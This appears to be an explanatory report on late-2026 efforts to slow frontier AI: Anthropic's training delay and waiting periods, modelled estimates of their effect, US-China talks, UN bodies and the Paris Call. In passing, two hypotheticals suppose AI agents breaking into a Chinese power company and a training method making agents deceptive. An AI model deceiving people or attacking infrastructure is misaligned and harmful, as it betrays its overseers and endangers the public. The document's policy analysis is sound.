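Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay within nine hours, but they had different ideas about what should follow (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would still be rapid. Musk had suggested giving competitors a week or two to examine each other's new models. Hassabis wanted an industry-funded standards body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. None of these proposals included a figure for how much slower AI should advance.

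Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed a coordinated slowdown. Zuckerberg argued each company already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and faces "significant liability" if it does not. Huang said market forces were enough and no new laws were needed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing and outside evaluators, but objected to a handful of companies controlling the effort.

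Liability gives a company good reason to avoid harms it would have to pay for, but weaker reason to avoid a catastrophe that would cost far more than the company is worth, since a bankrupt company cannot pay the rest. Liability also does little to reduce the pressure to cut corners when a rival is close behind.

### Anthropic's training delay

In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, submit to testing, and admit evaluators. The government could block training or release if a model's safety had not kept up with its capabilities. The legislation would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement.

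Anthropic took some steps without waiting for a law. It postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance the frontier to safety projects. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

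The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's postponement of one training run will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate comes from the group's model of how AI systems speed up AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small largely because Anthropic's staff can keep testing ideas with existing models, then use what they have learned when the run begins.

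A six-week wait for a new model may set research back by only a few days. If the model would have made Anthropic's research 6 percent faster, going without it for 42 days would set that research back by about two and a half days. This is a rough calculation; the 6 percent is only an illustration, and the AI Futures Project's model is more complicated. If the new model would have made research 50 percent faster, the same wait would set it back by about three weeks.

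Competition could further reduce the effect on the world. As in the earlier example with five actors, a developer acting alone can delay a capability's first arrival only by the length of its lead, and Anthropic and OpenAI were level on Epoch AI's index in October. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay can therefore use up much of a company's lead while barely changing when the world gets the technology.

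The delay may shape AI more than it postpones it. Anthropic says it will use the time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend). If this works, the next model will be safer even if it arrives almost as soon as it would have otherwise. Nobody outside the company can judge this until the model exists, and it may be hard to judge even then.

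Investors do not seem to have expected the six-week delay to cost Anthropic much. The company had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, and its share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, though it may have risen for other reasons.

### Waiting before using a new model for research

Under Amodei's proposed speed limit, a company that trains a much more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

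*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effects for superintelligence, while Lifland estimates them for two earlier milestones.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
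| 60 days | About 2 months later, for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months later, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days later |

The delay to superintelligence is longer than a single waiting period because developers wait again with each new generation, and each generation helps build the next. Häggström (2026) supposes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that six more generations of Claude may be needed once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, but the estimated delay is less than half of that because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, during each wait.

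Both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent. Lifland stresses that the results are very uncertain. The estimates also assume that the rule stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress, and Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that it covers every small improvement from January 2027. If only Anthropic waited, OpenAI could use its own new models immediately.

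Even so, a waiting period looks more promising than a single postponed training run. It slows the process that worries Amodei most, and a government could lengthen it without designing a new rule. Evaluators inside a company could check whether its researchers were using a model too early, but they would need to see a lot of internal work. A company might also get around the rule by releasing many small improvements and treating none of them as a new frontier model.

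### The United States and China

After Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), published by ChinaTechNews, quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that the next exchange was due in November.

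Both governments have committed in writing to hold talks and set up a channel. The published wording does not define an incident, require either country to report one, or limit what anyone may build.

An incident channel could still be useful. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, China might think the US government had ordered the attack. American officials could use the channel to explain what had happened and help stop the attack. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 had a similar purpose. It made a war through misunderstanding less likely, although it did not reduce the number of missiles. The two countries later negotiated arms limits, but mainly for other reasons.

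The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Thorbecke reported China's account, which was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". No written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

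*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. A person could be "involved" by approving every strike, by glancing at a list of targets that a machine had chosen, or by starting an operation and leaving the rest to the machine. These are very different rules, and they would be hard to verify because an observer cannot tell from a strike whether anybody approved it. Xi and President Biden left less room for interpretation in November 2024, when they made a narrower agreement affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

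On the day Trump and Xi met, Trump publicly rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump told other leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but said "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

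China's support for cooperation is encouraging, but China has had to give up little so far. A country that is behind gains from a rule that slows the leader, so China's willingness to accept inspections of its own data centres would be a better test. The United States has not offered to accept them either.

### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. It is to publish a yearly report summarising research on AI's opportunities and risks, without recommending particular policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments, companies and others. The Assembly planned Dialogue meetings in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

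They produce reports, discussions and summaries of those discussions, none of which binds a government or a company. The United States still opposed them, and was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

A scientific panel on AI could still help with one of the main obstacles to a pause, governments' disagreement about the danger. The obvious precedent is the UN's climate panel, which governments set up in 1988. Its first report, in 1990, helped lead to a climate treaty two years later. But the AI panel's yearly report is slow for a technology whose leading models change every few months. The AI panel also cannot make companies disclose their private research, which contains much of the best evidence.

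The Security Council held a session on AI in September 2026. Unlike the General Assembly, the Council can impose obligations on every UN member, as it did when it required them to adopt export controls for dangerous weapons. But the United States and China each have a veto, so the Council could extend a deal between them to other countries but cannot substitute for one.

Singapore has proposed a framework convention. Such treaties usually set out general aims and a schedule of meetings, and leave specific limits to later agreements. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer led to the Montreal Protocol about two and a half years later. The climate convention of 1992 led five years later to the Kyoto Protocol, which took effect seven years after that. A framework convention for AI could therefore be agreed fairly easily and still have no effect on the pace of AI for a decade.

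On 23 November, in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He cannot require them to do so. In 2023 he called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and governments ended that year with only a mandate for more talks. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to persuade governments to meet the new deadline.

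### The Paris Call

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The countries included France and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signers promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the declaration has no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

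The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Meta's absence fits Zuckerberg's view that companies should decide on safety for themselves. Google's is more surprising, since Hassabis had endorsed the direction of Amodei's plan two months earlier. The declaration therefore covers only two of the three companies at the frontier.

In some ways the Paris Call is weaker than the promises that 16 companies, including Google and Meta, made earlier at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company agreed to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. These promises were weak too, because each company chose its own threshold and judged whether it had crossed it. But a company that took them seriously might have had to stop a project, whereas it could follow the Paris Call without stopping any.

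Sharing alerts could still steer AI development. If one company found that a training method made its agents deceptive, a quick warning might stop others from repeating the mistake. This depends on companies being willing to admit failures to their competitors.

### Whether to slow down, and by how much

Many people who want to press ahead worry about China. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argues that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. He also challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that otherwise their talk of pacing would look like an attempt to get regulations that favoured them. Anthropic partly answered this with its November measures, which it took before any law required them, but they are too small to show what its motive is.

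Amodei shares some of this concern. The September essay accepts that democratic countries can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. The November essay calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Amodei also wants to keep the export controls on chips, which could extend the democracies' lead.

Another objection is that a pause now comes too late, because open-weight models are close behind the frontier and new developers need less and less compute. This is a strong argument against hoping to keep today's capabilities scarce, but a much weaker one against delaying capabilities that nobody has yet, since those are still likely to appear first at a few companies with a great deal of compute. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast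 as a year earlier. If that continues, safety researchers will have less time to study each new level of capability.

Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have been too early, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. This is a version of Collingridge's dilemma. Amodei's case for acting now works only if there is a period when models are advanced enough to study but not yet too dangerous to control.

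Other critics think the steps are far too weak. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and wants the driver to stop the car rather than slow down a little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry in order to raise its safety standards encourages everyone else to race towards superintelligence. US senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a forced pause that would make the most advanced AI illegal.

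Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Much of this disagreement is about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland expects to need many years. Even one year would be difficult to gain without China. Amodei puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months, so American companies that slowed down together could gain a year at best. Gould and Bostock's estimate for the 60-day waiting period is about four months. To gain two years, the United States would need either a much longer lead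 or an agreement that slowed China too.
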